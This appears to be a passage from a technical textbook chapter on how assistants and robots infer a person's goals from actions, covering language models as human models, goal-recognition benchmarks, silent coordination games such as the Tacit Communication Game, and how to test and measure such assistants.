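AssistanceZero trained with human models built from recordings of Minecraft players, and those models would be of little use in a kitchen. A language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, has already learned much about how people cook, tidy and build, so a designer can use it as the human model. The person does not have to say anything, because the assistant itself can describe their actions in words.

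*Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) was an early proposal to use a pretrained language model as a robot's model of human behavior. Human models written by hand rest on strong assumptions, and models learned from data need recordings of people that are expensive to collect. A pretrained language model might avoid both problems.

### From an action to a belief

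The assistant goes through five steps:

1. It describes the scene and what the person has done so far.
2. It proposes goals that would fit.
3. For each goal, it asks the language model what a person with that goal would do next.
4. It compares these predictions with what the person actually does.
5. It updates its belief with Bayes' rule.

Suppose a cook has cracked two eggs into a bowl and could want an omelette or pancakes. For each goal, the assistant asks the language model 20 times to choose the cook's next step from five possible actions. The model answers "pick up the flour" nine times for pancakes and never for an omelette. If the cook then picks up the flour, these raw counts rule out the omelette completely, which is the same mistake as assuming that people are perfectly rational. Adding one to the count for each action avoids this. The likelihood of picking up the flour becomes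 10/25 for pancakes and 1/25 for an omelette, so if the two dishes were equally likely beforehand, the probability of pancakes rises to 0.91.

The assistant can also directly read the probability that a language model gives to an action under each goal, an approach used in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025). This takes fewer queries than sampling, but many commercial providers do not make these probabilities available.

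In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), the language model writes short programs that might describe how the partner behaves. Each program predicts one action at a time. The method gives the predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With five actions and ε = 0.1, the partner's actual action has a probability of 0.9 if the program predicted it and 0.025 if it didn't, so one wrong prediction lowers a program's likelihood by a factor of 36 relative to a program that predicted that step correctly.

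Other methods use programs to describe the goal. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers programs that can specify subgoals and the order of steps, and tests them against a robot planner, so it doesn't need a fixed list of dishes. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the earlier step of choosing what to include in the model of the person. For instance, if the tomatoes are at the back of the fridge, the model needs a variable for whether the cook knows they are there.

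### Building a structure with a hidden goal

Mangalindan and colleagues used this approach in their building game. A person and a robot arm assemble nine coloured pieces on a 4×4×4 grid, and each has a private picture of the result. The researchers used a language model to avoid solving a separate planning problem for every picture the person could have, which a Boltzmann model of the person might require.

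The robot begins with four candidate pictures, each with a probability of 0.25. For each one, the language model lists moves that a person with that picture might make. A second query scores how well each list fits the person's moves so far. These scores take the place of likelihoods in Bayes' rule. The robot's planner, also a language model, then proposes a move based on the updated probabilities. An ordinary program checks that the piece is available, fits on the grid and has something underneath it. If the move fails this check, the program sends back the reason and the planner tries again.

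In the pilot study, five graduate students each played with three versions of the robot, in random order. All five finished the structure with the full system, taking 5.2 steps on average, and with a version that did not infer their goal, taking 6.4. With the third version, which used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, they averaged 10.2 steps and only one person finished. The other four gave up in frustration after 8 to 14 steps. The average trust score was 68.6 before the experiment, 84.9 after playing with the full system, 81.1 after the version without goal inference and 57.1 after the reinforcement-learning version.

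The two language-model versions differed only in goal inference, so comparing them gives the fairest estimate of its benefit, which is 1.2 steps, based on five people. The robot's belief in the right picture rose on average after each update, but each game had only two updates, and the rise may partly reflect what participants said to the robot.

The researchers also ran ten simulated games for each of three pairings, with a limit of 15 steps. Two reinforcement-learning players succeeded every time, in five steps. A reinforcement-learning player paired with a language-model player never succeeded. Two language-model players succeeded 60% of the time and averaged 12 steps. The reinforcement-learning policy had evidently learned to work with a partner like itself, much as Woodward and colleagues' assistants learned another network's habits. All five people succeeded with the language-model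 robot, while two language-model players often failed, so the people probably did much of the coordinating.

### Inferring goals from a list of actions

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test without speech in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. They gave four language models the rules of a task, the starting situation, the possible goals and some of the actions in a plan. The tasks ranged from stacking blocks to working at a dock and had about 14 possible goals on average.

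The language models were compared with a conventional program that looks for landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. For example, heating the pot would be a landmark for making soup. The program picks the goal for which the largest share of landmarks appears among the observed actions.

A recogniser could name several goals as equally likely. Accuracy in the table is how often the right goal was among those named. Precision gives less credit for longer lists, so a list of four goals that includes the right one gets a quarter of the credit.

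| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Accuracy, all seen | Precision, 10% seen | Precision, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 23.9% |

GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed with ten times as much evidence. It seems to have relied on general knowledge of which goals were plausible and made little use of the actions. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model than the commercial ones are thought to be, did almost as well as the landmark program once it had seen every action. It also wrote roughly six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, so the difference in their results may partly reflect how much each reasoned before answering. Writing more did not always help,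 since Qwen wrote the most and often returned no answer.

The researchers removed actions at random without telling the models that any might be missing, which made the test harder than it needed to be. Some models concluded that the remaining sequence was impossible. In other respects, the test was easier than inferring goals in a real kitchen, because every observed action was accurate and the models were given a list of possible goals.

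The models also received those actions as text. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) tested inference from pictures of hands moving blocks. Sixty participants saw someone's hand grasping one or two of five blocks, then judged which of two finished arrangements that person wanted. In other trials, they saw the starting and finished arrangements and judged which action came first.

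GenEA is a model that plans with a simulated body. It chooses actions such as picking up a block or putting it aside, works out the arm movements with small errors, and simulates what will fall. It applies the Boltzmann formula to whole plans, so plans that take less kinetic energy are more probable. This lets it recognise a shortcut in which lifting one block makes the blocks on top of it drop into place.

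The preferences GenEA inferred had a correlation of 0.88 with people's judgements, significantly higher than the correlations for GPT-5 and for a version of GenEA without the physics simulation. However, the researchers gave GenEA the blocks' exact positions, so it did not have to interpret a picture. Like Baker and colleagues' experiments, the study measures agreement with human observers, not whether those observers were right. But it suggests that working out what will happen when someone moves a block is more useful for inferring their preferences than knowing what people usually do with blocks.

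### Silence, faces and gestures

Deliberate signals pose a different problem because their meaning may not follow from their physical effect. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026) tests whether models can interpret such signals in short written conversations. One person speaks, and the other replies with silence, a facial expression (shown as an emoji) or a movement described in brackets. The model chooses the best of five interpretations.

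In one example, someone asks for help moving house at the weekend and gets no reply. The right answer is that the other person is indirectly refusing. For comparison, the researchers also tested indirect verbal replies, such as complaining of sore legs. Six undergraduates answered the same questions. The table shows five of the 15 models.

| | Reply in words | Reply without words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 46% |
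| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 54% |
| Llama 70B | 96% | 70% |
| o3 | 96% | 73% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 76% |
| People | 99% | 91% |

The models' average accuracy was 67% for movements, 51% for facial expressions and 45% for silence. More than half of the errors analysed were answers that were too vague. One example was that one person asked a question and the other did not respond, which is true but doesn't help an assistant decide what to do. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt helped the larger models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some and harmed others, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

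The researchers instructed the models to assume that both people were taking part in the conversation in good faith, which implies that the silence means something. When they removed that instruction, all four of the models they retested did worse. A real assistant has to work out whether a silence means anything, because a cook who says nothing for a minute usually isn't trying to communicate. The test also described the gesture in words, so it doesn't show whether a model could recognise one on camera.

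All 15 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Later models have been tested on related tasks, but not on this one. In *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026), people scored 90.6% on average at their first attempt and the best proprietary model scored 57.3%. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) tested general skills in simulated environments, and GPT-5.5 completed 83% of the interactive tasks while people completed 98%. That gap is smaller, but the benchmark does not isolate the ability to infer what somebody wants. None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so their scores may understate what the best models can now do.

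### Acting on a belief about a partner

An assistant can infer the right goal and still fail to help. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, in a game with two boxes. One agent knows which box contains a reward and tries to either guide or mislead the second agent. Over ten rounds, both can move, turn and change their facial expression, and they exchange words every third round. At the end, the game opens whichever box the second agent came closest to.

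Most models could not produce consistent signals with their movement and gaze. InternVL-14B could, at least when cooperating, but the second agent did not follow its signals. The researchers scored how well the second agent's choice matched the first agent's movement and gaze, from −1 for always opposite to 1 for always the same. InternVL-14B scored close to zero in every condition. A reference system with a purpose-built module for tracking beliefs scored 0.90 when the first agent simply headed for the reward.

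All 11 models were openly available and had fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. No people played the game, so nobody knows how well a person would read these signals.

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, used larger models and more realistic chores. A simulated robot and a simulated human, both controlled by the same language model, worked on 1,000 household tasks without exchanging messages about their plans. The researchers separately varied whether the agents could see what their partner was doing when they were in the same room, whether they could pool what they knew about where objects were, and whether they could predict their partner's next action before choosing their own.

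Seeing the partner reduced wasted work for all four models tested. For DeepSeek V3.2, unnecessary rearrangements fell from 38% of actions to 28%. Pooling knowledge of objects mainly saved time, shortening tasks by up to 25%. But prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and available information. These are the success rates for DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful of the four.

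| What the agents could use | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Only what each saw of the objects | 82.3% | 75.2% |
| Pooled knowledge of objects | 82.2% | 75.6% |
| The partner's visible activity | 83.6% | 78.4% |
| Both | 82.4% | 80.0% |

The researchers suspect that agents committed to their predictions too early. An agent that expects its partner to fetch the plates may leave them, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody fetches them. Even the best model correctly predicted the type of the partner's next action, such as picking up or placing, only about 35% of the time, or about 56% if naming what the partner was already doing also counted.

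This does not show that inferring goals is harmful. The agents had to name one next action, whereas an assistant that weighs several possible goals can choose an action that suits most of them. The prompts that asked for predictions were also longer and listed the partner's possible actions, which may have affected the results. The other models were two versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight model. The simulated human may also have behaved more like the robot than a real person would.

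An agent can also update its belief about its partner without changing its plan. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) call this the belief–action gap in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. They measure how often an agent correctly identifies what its partner is doing but continues with a task that doesn't complement it. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, an agent might correctly infer that its partner has started fetching onions and still go for an onion itself.

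The agent tracks its partner's current task with Bayes' rule and interrupts its own task only when the partner's actions contradict a confident, stable estimate. It checks for a contradiction before updating its belief, because the updated belief may already explain the surprising action. This narrowed the gap. Agents with simpler rules could earn similar rewards, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game. The partners were simulated, so the study does not show whether people would find the interruptions well timed.

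### Errors a builder should expect

Language models can rely on words and neglect visual input. When Yan and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, MiniCPM-8B behaved almost the same, while InternVL-8B gave clearer signals when cooperating. Gusmão and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models planned much worse when researchers disguised the names of objects and actions. An assistant built on such a model may work well when a cook talks but badly when the same cook is silent. It may also infer from the label "cake tin" that the cook is making a cake, when the cook is using the tin to store screws.

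A model may also assume that a person would act as it would. Goel and colleagues designed their agent this way because it has no access to how its partner really chooses actions, so it predicts them with its own controller. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that Gemini also predicted its partner's actions from what it would do itself, because pooling knowledge of objects improved its predictions about as much as seeing the partner did. The assumption works well when both agents run the same model, but an assistant that relies on it would misread a cook who washes up between steps, or adds the salt last, as having a different goal.

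The probabilities that models report need checking. Gusmão and colleagues found that all four models were overconfident when they had seen few actions, and that their explanations often contradicted their scores. The models also gave less attention to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.95 for goals that are right only 60% of the time, and a right move gains 1 point while a wrong one loses 9. The threshold rule requires a probability of 0.90, so the assistant acts and loses an average of 3 points per move.

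A builder can reduce the position effect by asking the model again with the goals in a different order and averaging the answers. To reduce overconfidence, the assistant can weaken each piece of evidence, which works much like lowering β. In the pancake example, taking the square root of each likelihood lowers the belief from 0.91 to 0.76. The builder has to set the amount of weakening using recordings in which the person's goal is known.

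Each extra query to a language model adds delay. In Gusmão and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 took about 15 to 17 seconds per problem, compared with about three for the landmark program, and GPT-OSS-20B took around two minutes on the researchers' own computer. A reach for a cup takes about a second. Mangalindan and colleagues chose a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, partly to keep the robot responsive, and ran the goal inference only on every second step. An assistant can also request the model's predictions while the person is still busy with the previous step, and then only has to compare them with what the person does next. For hand movements and pushes, the formulas for reaches and corrections are a better choice, and the language model can suggest which goals to include in them.

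## Testing an assistant that cannot use words

A test of whether an assistant can infer goals from actions has to rule out every other way it could learn them. Only the assistant's partner knows the goal. The two cannot speak, write or send symbols, but each can see the other's moves. Those moves should also be part of the task, because a cook has to prepare the meal with the same actions that signal the goal.

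Even without speech, an assistant can succeed by using information other than the person's actions. If 60% of the test meals are soups, an assistant that ignores the person and always makes soup will be right 60% of the time. If a score on the screen goes up after each correct step, the assistant can find the goal by trial and error. A tester can detect these problems by running the same assistant with the person's moves hidden, because anything it still gets right was not learned from those moves.

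Psychologists have used tests like this to study how people communicate without a shared language. Their results can help builders anticipate how an assistant's human partner will behave.

### The Tacit Communication Game

*Exploring the cognitive infrastructure of communication* (De Ruiter, Noordzij and colleagues, 2010) introduced the Tacit Communication Game, in which a sender and a receiver each control a shape on a 3×3 board. Only the sender sees the target position and orientation of both shapes. The sender moves first while the receiver watches, so the sender's path has to bring the sender's own shape to its target and also show the receiver where to go.

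Volman, Noordzij and Toni (2012), in *Sources of variability in human communicative skills*, tested 27 pairs of male students. Each pair practised one kind of problem until they solved ten in a row. The researchers then mixed in new problems, in which the sender's shape had fewer distinguishable positions than the receiver's. A sender with a circle, for example, could not show which way a triangle should point just by turning the circle.

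The pairs solved 95% of the familiar problems and 49% of the new ones. A blind guess would be right about 3% of the time, since a triangle can point four ways in any of nine squares. The table shows five of the strategies senders used on the new problems.

| What the sender did | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the square but not the direction | 17% | 20% |
| Went to the square, then stepped in the direction and back | 41% | 53% |
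| Stepped in the direction and back, then went to the square | 4% | 93% |
| Turned a rectangle the required number of times | 10% | 39% |
| Ran along the whole row or column | 6% | 39% |

The most popular strategy failed almost half the time. A rare strategy succeeded 93% of the time, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because few senders used it and their partners may have been unusually quick. Pairs solved more problems when they used only simple or only elaborate strategies than when they mixed the two.

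Volman and colleagues left one pair out of these averages. The sender tried six different ways of showing that the receiver's shape had to turn, but the receiver never turned it, and the pair solved none of the new problems. Psychologists often exclude such pairs, but someone testing an assistant should keep them, because the tester needs to find out whether the assistant ever misses part of the goal entirely.

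Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues (2012), in *Recipient design in human communication*, analysed the games of 46 players. Senders most often marked the receiver's square by pausing on it. To show a direction, they most often "wiggled" between that square and the one next to it. A pause works as a signal because a sender who only wanted to reach their own square would have no reason to stop there.

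Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, showed every step of the sender's path for the same length of time so that senders could not signal with pauses. Pairs also lost a point for each step. In samples of 29 and 31 pairs, receivers found the right square 87% and 88% of the time when the sender made a side trip into it, 63% and 76% when the sender zigzagged on the way past, and 42% and 29% when the sender passed straight through. Part of this difference comes from the layout of the board, since senders mostly made side trips when the receiver's square was off their direct route and therefore easier to pick out.

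### How a movement comes to count as a message

In the Tacit Communication Game, the receiver knows that the sender's path contains a message. A real assistant often doesn't know whether a person's actions contain one. In *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009) removed the receiver's advance knowledge with their Embodied Communication Game, which gives neither player the role of sender.

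Each player moves a stick figure around a box of four squares, each randomly coloured red, blue, green or yellow. Players see both figures move but only the colours of their own box. They score a point if they finish on the same colour, and the boxes always have at least one colour in common. The colours change every round, and a pair's result is its longest run of points.

Two players who chose squares at random would score in about 26% of rounds. If both always went to red when they had it, they would score in about 51%, and their longest scoring run in 200 rounds would typically be about seven. Five of the 12 pairs had longest runs of three to seven and said they had never managed to communicate. The other seven had longest runs of 14 to 83. With so few pairs, the true share of pairs that succeed could be anywhere from about 32% to 81%.

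Five of the seven successful pairs built their code in much the same way:

1. Both players began to go to the same default colour, usually red, whenever they had it.
2. A player without red did something odd, such as moving back and forth or circling the box.
3. The partner noticed and chose another colour, even though red was available.
4. After some mismatches, they settled on a second colour, and the odd movement came to mean that colour.
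5. They added movements for the other colours and answered each other's suggestions until they found a colour they shared.

In the other two pairs, one player invented a whole code and kept using it until the partner caught on.

The default colour mattered a great deal. In a second version of the game, the two boxes never shared the colour on which the pair had just scored, so pairs could not score twice in a row by relying on a default colour alone. A finished code would have worked as well as before, but only two of 12 pairs developed one.

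In 17 pairs across both versions, someone apparently tried to show that a movement was a message. The partner recognised this in all six pairs that already had a default colour and in three of the 11 that did not. Scott-Phillips and colleagues inferred recognition from whether the pair later used the movement in a working code, so they would have missed a partner who recognised a signal but never worked out its meaning.

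#### Movements with no other explanation

In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied what makes a stranger's movement look like a message. Participants watched a dot representing a person walking, seen from above, and rated how communicative its path looked. Paths that strayed further from the shortest route got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.80), as did paths that repeated a movement. When the researchers added walls that explained the same detours, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7.

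Royka and colleagues then used videos of a woman making hand movements, such as wiping off her hands. Other versions showed a similar movement in a place where it would achieve nothing, or the same movement three times. Participants chose which of two videos was communicative. People in the United States chose the displaced movement over the ordinary one 84% of the time and the repeated one 91% of the time. The Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, chose the displaced movement 56–58% of the time and the repeated one 61–63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers warn that the groups may have understood the task differently.

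In their account, a movement looks like a message when no ordinary goal explains it. Inefficiency alone is not enough, because someone who zigzags towards a door still seems to want to reach the door, and an exaggerated reach still ends at a cup.

An assistant can use the same reasoning by treating "this is a signal" as one more possible explanation for an action. Suppose 10% of a player's turns contain a signal, and a signalling player circles the box 30% of the time. If the pair has a default colour, a player who is not signalling goes straight to it and circles the box only 2% of the time. Seeing a circle then raises the probability of a signal from 0.10 to 0.63. If the pair has no default colour, players wander and might circle the box 20% of the time without meaning anything, so a circle raises the probability only to 0.14. This difference would explain why partners so often missed signals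 when they had no default colour. It also suggests that an assistant will find it easier to interpret a cook with steady habits than one who works differently every day.

### Gnomes at Night without speech

*Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the board game Gnomes at Night as a similar test for artificial agents. Two players move one token through a maze, but each faces different walls. Only the seeker knows where the treasure is. When the seeker's walls block the way, the helper has to move the token past them, and can infer the right direction only from the seeker's moves.

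The helper does the following on each turn:

1. It takes the seeker's moves since the helper's last turn.
2. It finds the shortest path between the places where those moves began and ended, and removes that path.
3. It compares the moves that are left with four learned sets of patterns, one each for left, right, up and down.
4. It picks the direction with the most matches, leaving out any that its own walls block.

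If the seeker goes up, then left and back right, the last two moves cancel out, so the helper treats them as a message. It learned the patterns beforehand by trying moves, with the seeker confirming whether each was the one it wanted.

Chen and colleagues compared this helper with two others. One moved more or less at random, and the seeker told the other directly which move it needed. They used 50 combinations of maze and treasure in each of two maze sizes, all new to the helper, and ran each combination 100 times. The helper that read the seeker's moves had a success rate 62% higher than the random helper's in the smaller mazes and 73% higher in the larger ones. The helper that received direct instructions succeeded almost every time. The one that read moves came within about 4% of that rate in the smaller mazes and 7% in the larger ones, but it needed significantly more steps because the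 seeker had to use moves to signal.

They also measured what the seeker learned about its partner. When the helper did not do what the seeker wanted, the seeker assumed that a wall had blocked the helper and planned around that wall from then on.

| Maze | Helper | Walls the seeker remembered | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | Random | 23.3 | 32% |
| 9×9 | Reads moves | 11.8 | 14% |
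| 12×12 | Random | 40.4 | 44% |
| 12×12 | Reads moves | 12.2 | 17% |

A misread signal can cause harm beyond a single mistake. If a cook holds up a pan and the robot ignores it, the cook may conclude that the robot cannot lift pans and stop asking it to.

The mazes were new, but the seeker was the same program from which the helper had learned its signals. The results show that an assistant can apply a known code in new places, but not whether it could work with a person who signals differently.

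### What common benchmarks leave out

Researchers often test assistants in the cooking game Overcooked. In its standard version, both cooks know from the start which soup to make, so the assistant has no goal to infer and can score well by keeping out of its partner's way and dividing up the work sensibly. To study coordination by itself, *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (2024) also removes goal inference from Gnomes at Night by showing both players the treasure.

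Watch-and-Help, a benchmark set in a simulated home, hides the goal from the assistant. But the assistant watches a complete demonstration of the task before helping with the same task in another home, so the benchmark does not test whether it can help while several goals are still possible. The person in the demonstration is also a planning program that has no reason to signal its goal. ChefWorld includes signals, but only from a simulated person who behaves as the robot's model assumes.

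### Agents that learned to point, guide and push

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) trained simulated agents that moved around a flat space with coloured landmarks. One agent might have the private goal of getting another to a particular landmark. At first, the agents could send abstract symbols, which they developed into a small vocabulary for colours and actions.

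The researchers then took the symbols away. If the agents could see where others were looking, the one that knew the goal looked at the landmark and the other went there. If they could see only each other's positions, the agent that knew the goal went to the landmark to guide the other. If the other agent could see neither gaze nor position, the one that knew the goal pushed it to the landmark.

A tester should treat pushing differently from the other two strategies, because it works even if the agent being pushed understands nothing. A test that checks only whether the agent arrives would give all three the same score. Mordatch and Abbeel give examples of these strategies but do not report how often each succeeded.

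All their agents also ran the same trained network, so each agent was paired with a copy of itself. That makes it easy for the agents to agree on a signal, but we can't tell from this setup whether anyone else would understand it.

### Two buttons and two objects

Suppose a person wants either a cup or a bowl and can press one of two identical buttons, which light up but do nothing else. The assistant sees the light and fetches an object. The left button could mean the cup and the right one the bowl, or the other way round. Both codes work perfectly, so chance determines which one two agents will settle on when they train together. The table shows the results of pairing agents from separate training runs.

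| | Assistant learned that left means cup | Assistant learned that left means bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Partner uses left for cup | 100% | 0% |
| Partner uses left for bowl | 0% | 100% |

With two buttons and two objects, strangers succeed 50% of the time on average, the same as guessing. With k buttons and k objects, there are k! possible codes. Two codes chosen at random agree on one object on average, so strangers succeed 1/k of the time. With five objects, a pair that scores 100% together would average 20% with strangers.

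People run into this problem less often because they look for a reason to prefer one code. If the cup stands on the left, most people will probably press the left button for it. In the Embodied Communication Game, players started with red more often than they would by chance, which gave strangers a common starting point. But people also invent private codes. *Integrating stereotypes and factual evidence in interpersonal communication* describes how pairs in a similar game settle on a few idiosyncratic strategies from an open-ended set.

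#### Testing with unfamiliar partners

A tester can expose private codes by training the same system several times from different random starting points and then swapping partners between runs. Ten runs give ten pairs that trained together and 90 that did not. In the button task, the pairs that trained together would score 100% and the others about 50%.

A high score with swapped partners doesn't show that the assistant will work well with people, because all ten runs use the same program and may share its quirks. If the program always favours the first button on its list, all ten assistants will agree but may still confuse a person. The tester therefore also needs partners of a different design and, eventually, people who have never worked with the assistant.

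Reporting the first attempt separately is useful because the average over all rounds also reflects learning. Over ten rounds of the button task, an assistant that guesses the code in the first round and corrects itself from the result will average 95%, while one that cannot learn will average 50%, even though both have a 50% chance of succeeding on the first attempt.

Testing with simulated partners takes few resources, but the partners have to resemble people. In *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*, Buidze, Yao and Gläscher (2025) had 40 people play the Tacit Communication Game as receivers with four simulated senders. People found the right square 67% of the time with a sender that simply made unexpected moves near the receiver's square, and 78% of the time with one that modeled how the receiver would interpret each path.

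The difference was not statistically significant, and the paper treats the two senders as comparable. However, its follow-up analysis slightly favoured a real difference, so 40 people were probably too few to tell. The paper also describes the simpler sender as more human-like, but that sender zigzagged in 66% of its messages, compared with only 21% and 27% for human senders in the earlier study. Blokpoel and colleagues had also concluded that people do consider the receiver's point of view, based on how senders changed their signals after a mistake. An assistant that does well with only one of these senders may have adapted to that sender's habits.

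### A procedure for the test

The following steps combine what these studies did well:

1. Choose goals that share their early steps, so that the assistant has to help before it can be certain.
2. Set aside some goals, rooms and partners that the assistant never meets in training. Test new goals and new partners separately, then together.
3. Show the goal only to the person, block speech, and check for leaks by hiding the person's moves from the assistant.
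4. Change the circumstances while keeping the signal the same. In the game described in *Instantaneous Conventions*, a wall hid useful clues from the receiver on some trials but not on others. In a kitchen, the tester could put a stack of pans in the way.
5. Have each person work with every assistant in a random order, and give all the assistants the same description.
6. Report every pair, including those that fail completely.

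The order in step 5 matters because someone who has worked out how to signal to one assistant will try the same signals on the next.

The tester also needs something to compare the results with.

| Comparison | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Whether the assistant helps at all | A second pair of hands can help even if it never infers the goal |
| Literal assistant | Whether a more elaborate reading of actions adds anything | A badly chosen β makes the literal assistant look worse than it is |
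| Fully informed assistant | How much is lost because the assistant does not know the goal | If it plans badly, the tested assistant seems close to the best possible |
| Human helper | What a person can do with the same information | An expert helper or awkward controls can shift the result either way |

Few studies include all four. The Minecraft study, for example, did not test people with a fully informed assistant, so its human results cannot show how much performance was lost because AssistanceZero was not given the plan.

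#### What to measure

**Time to a correct belief** is the number of actions the person takes before the assistant gives the right goal a high probability, such as 0.8. The tester should count up to the point after which the probability stays that high. Otherwise, an assistant that keeps switching between confident guesses will get credit for briefly guessing the right meal. The result also depends on how early the recipes start to differ.

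**Calibration** is how well the assistant's probabilities match its results. When it is 80% sure, it should be right about 80% of the time. But an assistant that gives each of 30 equally common meals a probability of 1/30 throughout the task is perfectly calibrated but useless. The tester can add a score that also rewards confidence in the right goal, such as −ln(p), where p is the probability the assistant gave that goal. Lower scores are better. The first assistant scores 3.4, while one that gives the right meal a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22.

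**Human actions saved** are easier to interpret as a share of the possible saving:

Share saved = (actions alone − actions with the tested assistant) / (actions alone − actions with the fully informed assistant)

If a person needs 40 actions alone, 30 with the tested assistant and 20 with the informed assistant, the tested assistant achieves half the possible saving. The count should include signals and waiting. A cook who saves five trips to the fridge but spends five turns holding up ingredients has saved no actions, though counting only cooking steps would show a saving of five.

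Counting **wrong moves** can favor an assistant that rarely acts over a useful one that fetches several things the person can easily put back. Weighting each wrong move by the work needed to undo it is better. Counting only the moves that people reverse would miss some wrong ones, because people sometimes settle for the wrong meal.

**Ratings** cover things that the other measures miss, such as whether people feel in control. Javdani and colleagues found that this feeling could fall even as the work got faster. But both ratings and behaviour depend on what people believe about their partner. Blokpoel and colleagues cite an experiment in which senders in the Tacit Communication Game paused longer on the receiver's square when they thought they were playing with a child, although the receiver was always the same adult. The extra pause gradually disappeared. People who hear that an assistant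 is a beginner may also signal more clearly at first, and a short test would then overstate the assistant's ability.

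## Actions and language compared as sources of preferences

Researchers keep people silent to study actions alone, but in daily life most people can talk to an assistant at least some of the time. The assistant's builders must therefore decide how much it should rely on what people do, what they say and how they answer questions, and they need a common measure to compare these sources.

### Information in bits

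The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is the probability the assistant assigns to each goal. Entropy is measured in bits. An assistant has one bit of uncertainty when it considers two meals equally likely, and none when it is certain.

In the sandwich-or-soup task, seeing the cook pick up a slice of bread first raises the agent's belief that the cook is making a sandwich from 0.50 to 0.60, which removes only about 0.03 bits of uncertainty. If the cook is perfectly rational, picking up a tomato first removes the full 1 bit, as does saying "soup". But such a cook picks up a tomato first only one time in six, so the first ingredient removes 0.19 bits on average.

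Errors reduce the information in both channels. With β = 1, the tomato removes only 0.10 bits of uncertainty. If an extractor fan makes the assistant mishear one answer in ten, the word "soup" removes 0.53 bits.

Language has a bigger advantage over actions when there are more possible goals. Thirty equally likely meals amount to 4.9 bits of uncertainty, and a cook can remove all of it by naming the intended meal. A choice between two options removes at most one bit on average, so the assistant would need to observe about five such choices even if it picked the options perfectly.

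The one-bit limit applies when the assistant picks the options, because it does not know the answer. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, compared this with a teacher who knows the goal and picks the options. Suppose there are four equally likely ways to lay a table. The assistant's best comparison will rule out two of them. A person who knows the right layout may find a pair of examples whose ranking fits only that layout, which rules out the other three and removes two bits of uncertainty. In simulations, learning a reward function took about 1.6 comparisons per feature when the learner chose them, and 0.8 when the teacher did. The simulated teacher always knew exactly what the learner believed, which a real person would not.

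Bits measure how far the assistant has narrowed the possibilities, not whether its belief has moved closer to the right goal. They also don't measure how much the difference between goals matters, so a bit that separates two soups counts as much as one that separates a safe meal from a meal that would harm a guest with an allergy.

### Every signal as a choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan describe demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and words in the same way. In each case, the person picks one option from a set, and the assistant asks what reward function would make that option a good choice. To interpret a signal, the designer has to specify the set of options C and a rule ψ, called the grounding, that translates each option into robot behaviour. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of a choice c under reward function r:

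P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β · average reward of ψ(c))

| Signal | What the person could have chosen | What the choice translates into |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any path | The path itself |
| Comparison | Either of the two paths shown | The preferred path |
| Push | Any push on the arm | The planned path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Instruction | Any instruction that suits the task | All the paths that fit the words, each equally likely |
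| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | The path so far, followed by standing still |

The options a person had matter as much for interpreting their words as for interpreting their actions. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still could have said that, so the robot can infer that they want it to go somewhere by a dry route.

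Because all the signals are evidence about the same reward function, the assistant can multiply their likelihoods. Suppose a cook picks up bread, which raises the assistant's probability that the cook wants a sandwich rather than soup to 0.60, and then asks for "something warm". If people who want soup say this three times as often as people who want a sandwich, the probability of soup becomes 0.67. The multiplication assumes that the signals are independent once the goal is known. If a cook has mixed up two recipes, they will say and fetch the wrong thing, and the assistant will treat one mistake as two independent pieces of evidence.

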